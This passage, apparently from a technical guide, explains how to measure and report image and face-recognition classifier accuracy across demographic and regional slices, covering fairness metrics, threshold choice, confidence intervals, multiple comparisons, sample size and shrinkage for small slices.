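| Balance of images with and without the label | As found, then 1 to 5 in each group | As found, then 1 to 4 in each group |

The gender study tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that can look for objects without further training because it compares images with written phrases such as "a photo of my umbrella". The researchers averaged CLIP's scores over 80 phrases for each label. They used a fifth of the images to choose a threshold for turning each label's scores into yes-or-no answers, and tested on the rest. After removing rare labels, they had 364 labels in Visual Genome, a collection of images in which people have marked and named the objects, and 72 in COCO.

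The researchers began with the method of earlier studies and changed it in steps. Many people in Visual Genome appear so small that an annotator could hardly judge their gender, so the researchers tried requiring the marked area to be at least 600 pixels, and then at least 5% of the image. They also dropped some family words, because annotators often used "mother" and "child" for a large and a small animal. Finally, they drew the same number of images for each group, with one image that had the label for every five that didn't.

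The changes to the groups mainly affected the true and false positive rates. The gap in false positives for "lace" grew when the researchers removed small figures, the gap for "wristlet" was no longer statistically significant, and gaps for some animals, such as bears, shrank without the family words. Some of these shifts likely occurred because each change to the images also changed the thresholds.

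Equalising prevalence mainly affected average precision. CLIP had seemed better at finding umbrellas, dresses and hair in pictures of women, but these gaps shrank or vanished, and the gaps for "earring" and "helmet" reversed. Dresses are presumably more common in pictures of women, which would raise average precision there even if CLIP recognised them equally well in both groups. Averaged over all labels, the original method showed no significant difference between the groups in either dataset, while the balanced one showed that CLIP did better on pictures of men.

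The geography study compared two networks of different designs, ViT and TResNet, both trained on ImageNet-22K. Equalising prevalence tended to shrink the gaps between continents for both networks. It also changed how the networks compared, and for "bookcase" it changed which one had the larger gap.

The way labels were matched to categories also affected the results. One list matched Dollar Street's "parking lots" to "garage" and "roofs" to "roof", while the other used the competition's narrower categories and matched the same labels to "parking meter" and "tile roof". ViT's gap for Africa was larger with the narrower categories, but a network isn't wrong when it doesn't report a parking meter in a photograph of an empty car park.

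Many of the largest gaps came from labels with very few images. "Musical instrument" had one image from Africa and seven from Europe, and "dishwasher" had two from Africa and four from Asia. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out rare labels when using Dollar Street, although the evaluation then covers fewer objects.

Some large gaps remained after all these corrections, so the researchers looked at the pictures to find out why. Often the same label covered different objects. About 30% of the photographs from Asia labelled "shower" showed a bucket or basin, compared with fewer than 5% of those from Europe. Some "neckties" in pictures of women were hair ties. Other labels were guesses, such as "dress" when the picture didn't show whether the woman was wearing a dress or a shirt.

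Balancing controls how often a label appears but not what appears alongside it. If ties come with suits more often in pictures of men, a classifier can use the suit as a clue there and not elsewhere. A balanced set also no longer resembles users' images. Reporting the true and false positive rates together with the prevalence is a safer way to compare slices, and it lets readers work out the precision for their own images. With the rates used above, a buyer that expects bicycles in 2% of its photographs would get a precision of 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%.

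### One threshold, different error rates

Even the true and false positive rates depend on the threshold, and a threshold that suits one group may not suit another. A face verification system, for example, gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches the threshold. Its false positive rate, called the false match rate, is the share of pairs showing different people that it matches. If pairs of strangers from one group tend to get higher scores than pairs from another, the same threshold produces more false matches in that group.

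Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, measured this in openly available models that accept images and text. They showed each model two faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to belong to the same person. One of their test sets, RFW, has 6,000 pairs from each of four groups, which it calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Half the pairs in each group show the same person.

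The most accurate model, FaceLLM-8B, had an overall error rate of 29.5% on RFW at its equal-error threshold, where it wrongly matches strangers as often as it misses genuine pairs. At that threshold, the highest false match rate of any group was 4.76 times the lowest and 47.8 points above it, which implies rates of about 61% and 13%. With a separate equal-error threshold for each group, error rates ranged from 21.2% for the Asian group to 35.3% for the African group, a gap of 14 points. Most of the gap at the shared threshold therefore came from where that threshold fell in each group's range of scores.

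A phone or a passport gate normally applies the same threshold to everyone, so using a separate threshold for each group makes a system look fairer than it is in use. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, which recommends one threshold for all groups and separate error rates for each. The table's caption should state the threshold, because changing it can widen or narrow the gap between groups, as tests of the face search used by British police have also shown.

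### Summing up many slices in one number

A table with 50 rows is hard to take in, so evaluators often add a single figure for how unequal the rows are. Common choices are the largest accuracy minus the smallest, the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and worst-slice accuracy. They can point to different models, as in this invented example:

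| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in four slices | 96%, 95%, 94%, 84% | 85%, 84%, 83%, 82% |
| Largest minus smallest | 12 points | 3 points |
| Ratio of error rates | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Variance | 23.19 | 1.25 |
| Worst-slice accuracy | 84% | 82% |

Model Q has the smaller gap, ratio and variance, but model P is more accurate in every slice. A developer who aimed only to reduce the gap could make the classifier less accurate for the best-served groups. That wouldn't raise worst-slice accuracy, but worst-slice accuracy doesn't measure how well the classifier does in the other slices.

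Variance takes every slice into account but doesn't show whether accuracy is lower on a few slices or on most of them. Slice accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 80% have a variance of 18.75, as do accuracies of 80%, 80%, 80% and 90%. The largest gap and the worst-slice accuracy are also the same, although the first classifier has the lower accuracy on one slice and the second has it on three.

With many slices, the average gap across all pairs barely responds to a problem that affects only one, as *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) points out. Suppose one slice is 20 points below the rest, which are all equal. With four slices, three of the six pairs include the low slice, so the average gap is 10 points. With 20 slices, only 19 of the 190 pairs include it, so the average is 2 points. The paper therefore proposes reporting the maximum and the variance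 as well.

*Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest value of a metric by the highest. This ratio depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Accuracies of 96% and 98% have a ratio of 0.98, which looks almost perfect, but the corresponding error rates of 4% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5.

The largest gap also tends to be overestimated when there are many slices, because chance pushes some of them apart. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that sampling noise can't plausibly explain. If a group is 8 points behind the rest of the population and the interval for that difference runs from 3 to 13 points, the group counts as 3 points behind. If the interval runs from −1 to 17, it counts as zero. This stops tiny slices from dominating the result. But a group can score zero because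 the test set has too few images of it, so the image count still has to appear beside the score.

In *Beyond base metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) found that different ways of combining subgroup results into a summary could lead to conflicting verdicts on the same system. They argue that evaluators should justify the summary they choose, since each one builds in a view of what fairness requires. Publishing the results for every slice lets readers who disagree with that choice apply a different summary.

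### Absolute and relative gaps

The choice between subtracting error rates and dividing them can reverse a ranking of real systems. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, took published results for five face-recognition algorithms and compared women with men. These are the figures for white faces, where the rates are true positive rates:

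| Algorithm | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Ratio of error rates | Images per group needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 9.6 | 1.69 | 279 |
| 2 | 89.4% | 96.6% | 7.1 | 3.07 | 205 |
| 3 | 90.1% | 97.1% | 7.0 | 3.42 | 193 |
| 4 | 92.7% | 95.8% | 3.1 | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 95.8% | 98.8% | 3.0 | 3.46 | 462 |

Algorithm 1 has the largest gap between the failure rates for women and men, about ten percentage points, but the smallest ratio between them. Algorithm 5 has the smallest gap, about three points, but the largest ratio, at 3.46. Women are still much better off with algorithm 5, which fails on 4.2% of them, compared with 23.3% for algorithm 1.

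The last column shows the measure that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose, the number of images a statistical test would need to detect the difference. The harder a gap is to detect, the smaller they consider the bias. With error rates ε₁ and ε₂, their formula is

N = ½ × (z / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂))²

where z is a constant that depends on how certain the test must be. It ranks algorithm 4 as the least biased. A gap of 10 points counts for more when errors are rare: N is 319 for error rates of 20% and 30%, but only 42 for 0% and 10%. When one error rate is double the other, the reverse holds, and N rises from 88 for rates of 20% and 40% to 463 for 5% and 10%. This makes it a compromise between the gap and the ratio. It measures how visible a difference is, however, and a difference that is hard to detect can still be costly if each error is serious.

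Ratios become unstable as systems improve, because a group with almost no errors makes the denominator almost zero. Öztürk and colleagues tested FaceLLM-8B on a second dataset, IJB-C. At the equal-error threshold, the largest gap in false match rates between ethnic groups was 2.0 points, and the ratio was 1.53. At a stricter threshold, set so that 1% of all pairs of strangers matched, the gap fell to 1.2 points while the ratio rose to 4.91. When the threshold let only 0.1% of those pairs match, the lowest rate was so close to zero that the ratio was effectively infinite.

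The simplest remedy is to print both error rates. Readers can calculate the gap and the ratio from "4.2% and 1.2%", but they can't recover either rate from "3.46 times" alone.

### When fairness metrics disagree

Öztürk and colleagues also compared several summaries on the same models. Besides the gap and the ratio, they divided the highest false match rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which is steadier than dividing by the lowest rate. They also used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For K groups with error rates e₁ to eₖ, it is

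G = (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j) / (2K × sum of the error rates)

It is 0 when all the groups have the same rate. When every error falls on one group, it reaches its maximum of (K − 1)/K, or 0.75 for four groups. Three of the models gave these results for ethnicity on IJB-C at the equal-error threshold:

| Model | Overall error rate | Gap (points) | Ratio | Ratio to geometric mean | Gini |
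|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 3.3 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0.059 |

Of the eight models that gave usable scores, FaceLLM-8B is the fairest by the gap, Idefics3-8B by the ratio to the geometric mean, and Qwen2-VL-2B by the ratio and the Gini coefficient. But Qwen2-VL-2B is wrong about a third of the time. On RFW, Ovis1.5 had the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.020, with an error rate of 49.2%, about the same as random guessing. A model that can't tell faces apart has similar error rates for every group, so a fairness score means little without the model's accuracy.

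These models are small and far less accurate than dedicated face-recognition systems, but the disagreement comes from the arithmetic and would arise with any system. The testing company Fime and academic partners reached a similar conclusion after evaluating 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* explains that the right metric depends on the type of bias. In October, Sanon (2026) reported the overall finding in *Certifying fairness in face recognition* that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. The ISO standard doesn't prescribe a single metric either, according to Öztürk and colleagues. It calls for differences and ratios for each group.

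Some of the evidence that fairness metrics disagree is weak. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports high scores on a new index of disagreement for two face-recognition models, but it groups people by which range of letters their names begin with. Accuracy and both error rates also rank the groups in the same order in the per-group results. The figures are inconsistent too, since the paper gives one group an accuracy of 90%, while that group's false positive rate of 5% and false negative rate of 3% imply an accuracy between 95% and 97%.

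### A sample table

The table below gives example rows, with invented figures, for a program that decides whether a photograph shows a stove. All regions share one threshold. The intervals are deliberately cautious, as wide as they would be if each household had supplied only one photograph.

| Slice | Images | Households | Images with a stove | Accuracy (95% interval) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
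|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 (50%) | 85% (82–88%) | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Region B | 1,000 | 250 | 100 (10%) | 89% (85–93%) | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Region C | 400 | 100 | 200 (50%) | 75% (67–83%) | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| All images | 3,400 | 850 | 1,300 (38%) | 85% (83–87%) | 77% | 10% | 83% |

Region B has the highest accuracy and the lowest precision, but the program makes mistakes there at the same rates as in region A. Accuracy and precision differ between the two regions because few of region B's photographs show a stove. In region C, the program misses 40% of the stoves, twice the share it misses in the other regions, even though its precision there is only three points below region A's.

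## How do small slices distort comparisons?

A slice's accuracy depends partly on which photographs are in the test set. A different batch from the same country would give a slightly different figure, or a very different one if the batch were small. Small slices therefore tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a results table. Evaluators who ignore this noise will report false gaps, but they will also miss real gaps if they dismiss every uncertain result.

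### The margin of error

Suppose a classifier would be right on a share p of all the photographs that could belong to a slice, and the test set contains n of them, drawn independently. Each image scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average score is p. The variance of one score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of correct answers has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured accuracy tends to be from the true one:

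standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In a reasonably large slice, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. This distance is the 95% margin of error. The standard error depends on the true accuracy, which is unknown, so evaluators usually substitute the measured accuracy. At 80% accuracy, 25 images give a standard error of √(0.16/25), or 8 points, and a margin of about 16 points. With 2,372 images the margin is 1.6 points, so making it ten times narrower takes roughly a hundred times as many images.

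The measured gap between two slices includes the sampling error of both. Its standard error is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two slices, and the smaller slice usually contributes most of it. If a classifier has 75% accuracy on a slice of 50 images and 80% on a slice of 10,000, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 12 points, and adding more images to the large slice hardly changes it.

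Checking whether the two slices' intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating the interval for the gap. With 400 images each and accuracies of 80% and 74%, the slices' intervals overlap, running from 76% to 84% and from 70% to 78%. But the interval for the gap runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points, which excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true accuracies were equal, a gap this large would occur less than 5% of the time.

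### Intervals near 0% and 100%

The simple standard error formula is unreliable when a classifier gets nearly every image right or nearly every image wrong. If the classifier gets all 25 images right, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/25) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 25 right about 7% of the time.

The trouble comes from using the measured accuracy to estimate the noise. The statistician Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 instead includes every true accuracy p that would put the measured accuracy, p̂, within z standard errors of it, where the standard error is computed from p itself:

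(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n

Solving this quadratic inequality for p gives the Wilson interval, with z = 1.96 for 95%:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is centred on the accuracy the slice would have with about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones. Adding these answers shifts the centre a great deal in a slice of 25 images but hardly at all in one of 2,000.

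| Correct answers out of 25 | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64–96% | 61–91% |
| 24 | 88–104% | 80–99% |
| 25 | 100–100% | 87–100% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They wrote about tests of language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any answers marked right or wrong. For each randomly chosen true accuracy, they simulated 200 test sets at each of several sizes and computed the intervals. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times to measure how much the accuracy varies, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval contained the true accuracy at close to the stated rate, even for very small test sets.

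### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Evaluators often report the difference between the best and the worst slice, which can be large by chance alone when slices are small. Suppose a test set has ten slices of 50 images, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80% on all of them. The measured accuracy of each slice then has a standard error of 5.7 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard deviations on average, so the expected difference is about 17 points. The best slice will typically score about 89% and the worst about 71%.

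If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on every slice and each slice has 50 images, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy is about 6 points with two slices and about 28 points with 100. The expected gap grows with the number of slices, even if the classifier stays the same. If the evaluator collected 50 new images for the worst slice, its expected accuracy would be 80%.

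Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects other summaries too. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 groups, all six measures they examined overstated the true differences: the largest difference, the ratio of the highest value to the lowest, the largest distance from the mean, the average distance from the mean, the variance, and an index from research on income inequality. The average distance from the mean is too high because noise in either direction counts as a positive distance, so errors don't cancel out.

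Small slices can mislead an evaluator who wants to know which attribute affects a classifier's performance more. If the same people are split evenly into 15 age groups or 40 language groups, the language groups are smaller, so their results are noisier. Performance will then seem to vary more by language than by age, even if the true variation is the same.

For the variance, the excess has a simple formula. With K groups whose standard errors are s₁ to sₖ,

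expected observed variance = true variance + (s₁² + … + sₖ²)/K

The evaluator can therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance, and report zero if the result is negative. In the example with ten slices, that average is 32 squared points. An observed variance of 50 would fall to 18, and the standard deviation would fall from 7.1 points to 4.2. Lum and colleagues took this correction from older statistical work, including research that combines the results of many medical or social studies.

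They also found that putting an interval around the corrected variance is harder than it looks. A bootstrap sample draws at random from data that already contain sampling noise, so it contains about twice as much noise as the original. Subtracting the noise once leaves the bootstrapped variances too high. Their "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both layers, replacing p(1 − p)/n for each group with

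2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

They tested the method on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. The table gives the share of 95% bootstrap intervals that contained the true variance:

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people each, all with 80% accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 to 90 people, all with 80% accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
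| 50 people each, accuracy from 10% to 90% | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| 10 to 90 people, accuracy from 10% to 90% | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had the same true accuracy, the uncorrected interval indicated a difference every time. Lum and colleagues then trained a program to predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The test set had about 14,650 people, but only about 15 of them (0.1%) were in the oldest of the eight age groups. Without a correction, true positive rates appeared to differ by race and age. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were also consistent with no difference.

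The correction applies to the variance but not to the difference between the best and worst slices, which is still the more common figure. It also can't identify which slice is truly worse.

### Testing many slices at once

When a classifier performs equally well on two slices, a 5% significance test comparing them gives a false alarm one time in 20, on average. If an evaluator runs 20 independent comparisons of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In the earlier example of ten attributes and their pairs, comparing each of the 435 slices with the rest of the test set would produce about 22 significant results by chance.

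The ten equal slices of 50 images can be compared in 45 pairs. A gap between two slices chosen in advance counts as significant if it exceeds 15.7 points. But chance alone separates the best and worst slices by about 17 points on average, so an evaluator who picks out those two and applies the ordinary test will usually find a significant gap even when the classifier is equally accurate on both.

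The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, each must pass a test at the 0.11% level, which raises the required gap from 15.7 points to about 26. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It ranks the comparisons by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the slices were equal. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of any false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported, which suits an exploratory search whose findings will be tested again.

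All three corrections need the true number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison run, including those a researcher might want to leave out of the report. An evaluator who compares 45 pairs and publishes three must still correct for 45. Choosing a few comparisons beforehand makes the correction milder.

### How many images a comparison needs

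Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two slices with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ and average p̄, *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the number of images needed in each slice as

n = (z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, this is (1.157 + 0.496)²/0.0025, or about 1,090.

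| True accuracies | Images needed in each slice |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | about 6,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many images. The Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons raises the number of images needed to detect a five-point gap from 1,090 to about 2,350.

With 50 images per slice, the test would detect a true gap of five points about 9% of the time. To be statistically significant, the measured gap would have to be at least 16 points, more than three times the true one. Significant gaps in small slices are therefore likely to be exaggerated, even when they are real.

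Evaluators often can't enlarge an existing test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the test set's size to calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the test would find with the chosen power, and deciding whether the test is worth running. With 100 images per slice and 80% accuracy in the more accurate slice, the minimum detectable effect is about 18 percentage points.

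A true positive rate is calculated only from images that truly have the label. In the earlier table for a stove detector, region B had 1,000 photographs, but only 100 showed a stove, so its true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of 8 points even if every photograph comes from a different home. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) makes the same point about programs that predict disease. The study simulated patients for 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 attributes, such as insurance and income. How often an attribute produced a significant result was only moderately correlated with the size of its gap (0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could detect raised the correlation to 0.78. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects which groups were large enough to test.

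### Many photographs of the same home or person

These formulas assume that the images are independent, which photographs of the same home usually aren't. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a home are. It is 0 if knowing the result for one photograph reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if the classifier gets all of a home's photographs right or all of them wrong. With m photographs from each home, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor called the design effect, and the slice contains as much information as a smaller number of independent images:

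effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Region C in the stove table had 400 photographs from 100 homes and an accuracy of 75%. If ρ is 0, the margin is 4.2 points. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of photographs is 400/2.5 = 160 and the margin is 6.7 points. The table uses the worst case, a ρ of 1, which leaves 100 effective photographs and a margin of 8.5 points.

Taking more photographs of the same people soon stops helping. The skin-tone test by Schumann and colleagues used 1,515 photographs of 19 people, or about 80 each. If ρ were 0.3 for a classifier tested on them, the photographs would provide as much information as about 62 independent images. Even a million photographs of the same 19 people would provide no more than 19/0.3, or about 63, images' worth, so the evaluator would need more people to learn more.

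An evaluator can estimate the standard error directly by multiplying the two scores' deviations from the average for every pair of images from the same home, then adding these products to the usual variance. This widens the margin of error when photographs from one home tend to succeed or fail together. Bowyer and colleagues found that this clustered standard error still produced unreliable intervals in small test sets. The Wilson interval can also allow for clustering, as *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* explains for survey data. One common adjustment replaces n, the number of images, with the effective number of images.

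### How quickly intersectional slices shrink

Each attribute added to a slice divides it again. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, and attributes with more values multiply them faster. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for Europe with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups before considering age. A test set of 50,000 images divided evenly among them would have about 19 in each, and real groups are far from equal in size.

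*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly groups shrink when attributes are combined. In its data on 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 were women, 620 of those women were over 80, and 6 of those over 80 were Hispanic. Splitting the patients by gender, age and ethnicity produced 32 groups. Eight had fewer than 10 people, and nearly half had fewer than 25. If a model is right about four of the six Hispanic women over 80, its measured accuracy is 67%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 90%.

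### The smallest group in which a gap can be detected

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how extreme a small group's results must be before they count as evidence. It tests whether programs that approve or reject people reject one group at a different rate from everyone else. The same method works for error rates.

| Share rejected in the whole population | Size of group | Rejections needed to show a disadvantage |
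|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

When a program rejects 90% of people overall, a group of fewer than 35 can't provide enough evidence of a disparity, even if every member is rejected. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone. Similarly, when a task is so hard that an image classifier fails on 90% of all images, a small slice has almost no room to do measurably worse.

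The test uses a standard formula based on the bell curve when there are at least 30 approvals and 30 rejections both inside and outside the group. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which assumes at first that all combinations of rates are equally likely. A program then draws thousands of combinations that fit the observed counts and computes the gap for each. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the test reports a disparity.

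They compared this test with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points, using data on criminal defendants and on incomes. Across 20 random training/test splits of each dataset, the fixed limit flagged small groups whose intervals included zero and missed smaller but statistically clear gaps in large groups. It flagged one small group of defendants in about half the splits, although the group's interval included zero in all of them.

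Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the resolution limit as the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the November paper that counts only the part of a gap that noise can't explain, places the limit where the statistical uncertainty becomes larger than the disparity being measured. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on a very large population and 65% on one group. The margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 42 points if the group has 5 images and 8.5 points if it has 120, so the gap is detectable with 120 images but not with 5.

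### When an uncertain result is mistaken for equality

A test may find no significant gap because it used too few images to detect one. Suppose two slices of 50 images each have accuracies of 80% and 68%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −5 to 29 points, so the gap isn't significant. But the data are as consistent with a gap of 24 points as with no gap, so it would be a mistake to call the slices equal. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit tested the wrong thing, or the group was too small.

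Showing that two slices are about equal requires its own standard. The evaluator must first decide how large a gap would matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, instead of testing whether it is exactly zero. The evaluator can also use the tolerance to confirm approximate equality, by checking that the whole interval lies inside it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the possible results are:

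| 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 14 points | The gap is larger than the tolerance |
| 1 to 9 points | There is a gap, but it may be within the tolerance |
| −2 to 3 points | Any gap is within the tolerance |
| −5 to 29 points | Unresolved |

Showing that two slices differ by less than five points takes even more images than detecting a five-point gap. If both slices truly have 80% accuracy, each needs about 1,350 images for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference falls within five points of zero.

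Himmelreich and colleagues make the choice of default explicit by setting a minimum accuracy for every group. Their "optimist" assumes the classifier meets the minimum until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" assumes it doesn't. For a group with measured accuracy A and standard error s, the optimist accepts any minimum up to A + 1.64s, and the pessimist accepts only those up to A − 1.64s. If a group of 25 has a measured accuracy of 80%, the optimist would accept a minimum of 93%, while the pessimist would accept only 67%. For a group of 1,000 with the same accuracy, the figures are 82% and 78%.

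Under the optimist's rule, a developer could benefit from collecting little data on a group the classifier serves badly. Himmelreich and colleagues tested for this effect by training programs on growing portions of 18 datasets. The optimist's figure tended to rise as the data grew, which they took as a sign that the rule doesn't discourage data collection in practice. But the extra data also improved the programs. If a developer only adds test images for a finished classifier, the margin shrinks, so the optimist's figure will usually fall.

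Some measures weaken the standard for small groups by design. One well-known proposal multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. The 70-point gap becomes 0.7 if the group is 1% of the data and 14 if it is 20%. Himmelreich and colleagues object that a group ten times smaller can have a gap ten times larger and still pass, and that a developer can improve the score by including fewer people from the group.

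Minimum-size rules remove small groups altogether. In the diabetes data, a minimum of 25 people would exclude nearly half of the 32 groups. Herlihy and colleagues report that evaluators commonly leave such groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving them out can further marginalise people who are already marginalised. Groups missing from a test set often have few images in the training data too, so the classifier may be especially likely to fail on them.

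A minimum image count is still reasonable for deciding which slices to rank or include in a headline gap, since a slice of six images could easily come first or last by luck. Smaller slices should stay in the table, marked as unresolved, with their image counts and intervals. Readers can then see which groups had too few images to assess, and the evaluator knows where to collect more or borrow information from similar slices through shrinkage or regression.

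## What can be done when a slice has too few images?

The most reliable way to fix a small slice is to collect more images. When an evaluator can't do that, statistical methods can improve the estimate by using machine-labelled images or results from other slices.

### Collecting equal numbers from each slice

Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 labelled photographs, and 90% of a classifier's users live in region A and 10% in region B. A random sample of users' photographs would contain about 900 from region A and 100 from region B. The evaluator could instead collect 500 from each. If the classifier's true accuracy is 92% in region A and 65% in region B, the 95% margins of error are:

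| Margin of error for | 900 from A, 100 from B | 500 from each |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Region B | 9.3 points | 4.2 points |
| The gap | 9.5 points | 4.8 points |
| All users | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

Using equal numbers of images from the two groups halves the margin of error on the accuracy gap and barely widens the margin for all users. The best split for measuring this gap would be about 360 and 640, with more images from the group whose accuracy is closer to 50%, because its measured accuracy is noisier. But that split would narrow the margin on the gap only to 4.6 points, and the evaluator would need to know the accuracies beforehand to choose it.

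The unweighted average over the balanced set is 78.5%. To estimate the accuracy for all users, the evaluator weights each slice by its share of the population, which gives 89.3%. A buyer can instead weight the slices by its own mix of images. The population estimate requires reliable population shares and images that are typical of their slice.

Balancing increases the overall figure's margin of error more when there are many slices and one of them is very large. Suppose the 1,000 photographs come from 50 countries, 20 from each, but 60% of users live in one country. The 20 photographs from that country make up 60% of the weight in the overall estimate. If accuracy is 80% in every country, the margin of error for all users is 10.6 points, compared with 2.5 for a random sample of 1,000. An evaluator who needs both overall and per-country figures can set a minimum for every country and distribute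 the remaining photographs by population.

If photographs are plentiful but labels are expensive, the evaluator can also choose which photographs people should label. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) treats this choice as an optimisation problem for comparing two subgroups. A predictive model provisionally labels every item, and the method selects items for people to label, either all at once or in stages as results come in.

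### Shrinkage

Shrinkage estimates a slice's accuracy by taking a weighted average of its measured accuracy and the classifier's mean accuracy across slices. Suppose a classifier gets 15 of a slice's 25 images right, or 60%, and its mean across slices is 80%. Averaging in the 80% makes the noisy 60% estimate steadier, though the 80% mostly describes other groups. The weights depend on how noisy the slice's measured accuracy is and how much accuracy truly differs between slices.

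At 80% accuracy, the standard error for 25 images is 8 points, so the noise variance is 64 squared points. (Using the overall accuracy here is safer than using the slice's own 60%, which is itself uncertain.) Suppose the true accuracies of the slices vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. The weight on the slice's own data is

weight = true variance / (true variance + noise variance) = 25 / (25 + 64) = 0.28

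and the estimate is

0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 80 = about 74%

The evaluator can estimate the true variance from the results, using the correction that Lum and colleagues use. Here, an observed variance of 89 would give an estimate of 89 − 64 = 25. If the estimate is zero or less, every slice gets the overall mean. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the assumption about how much slices differ comes from the data.

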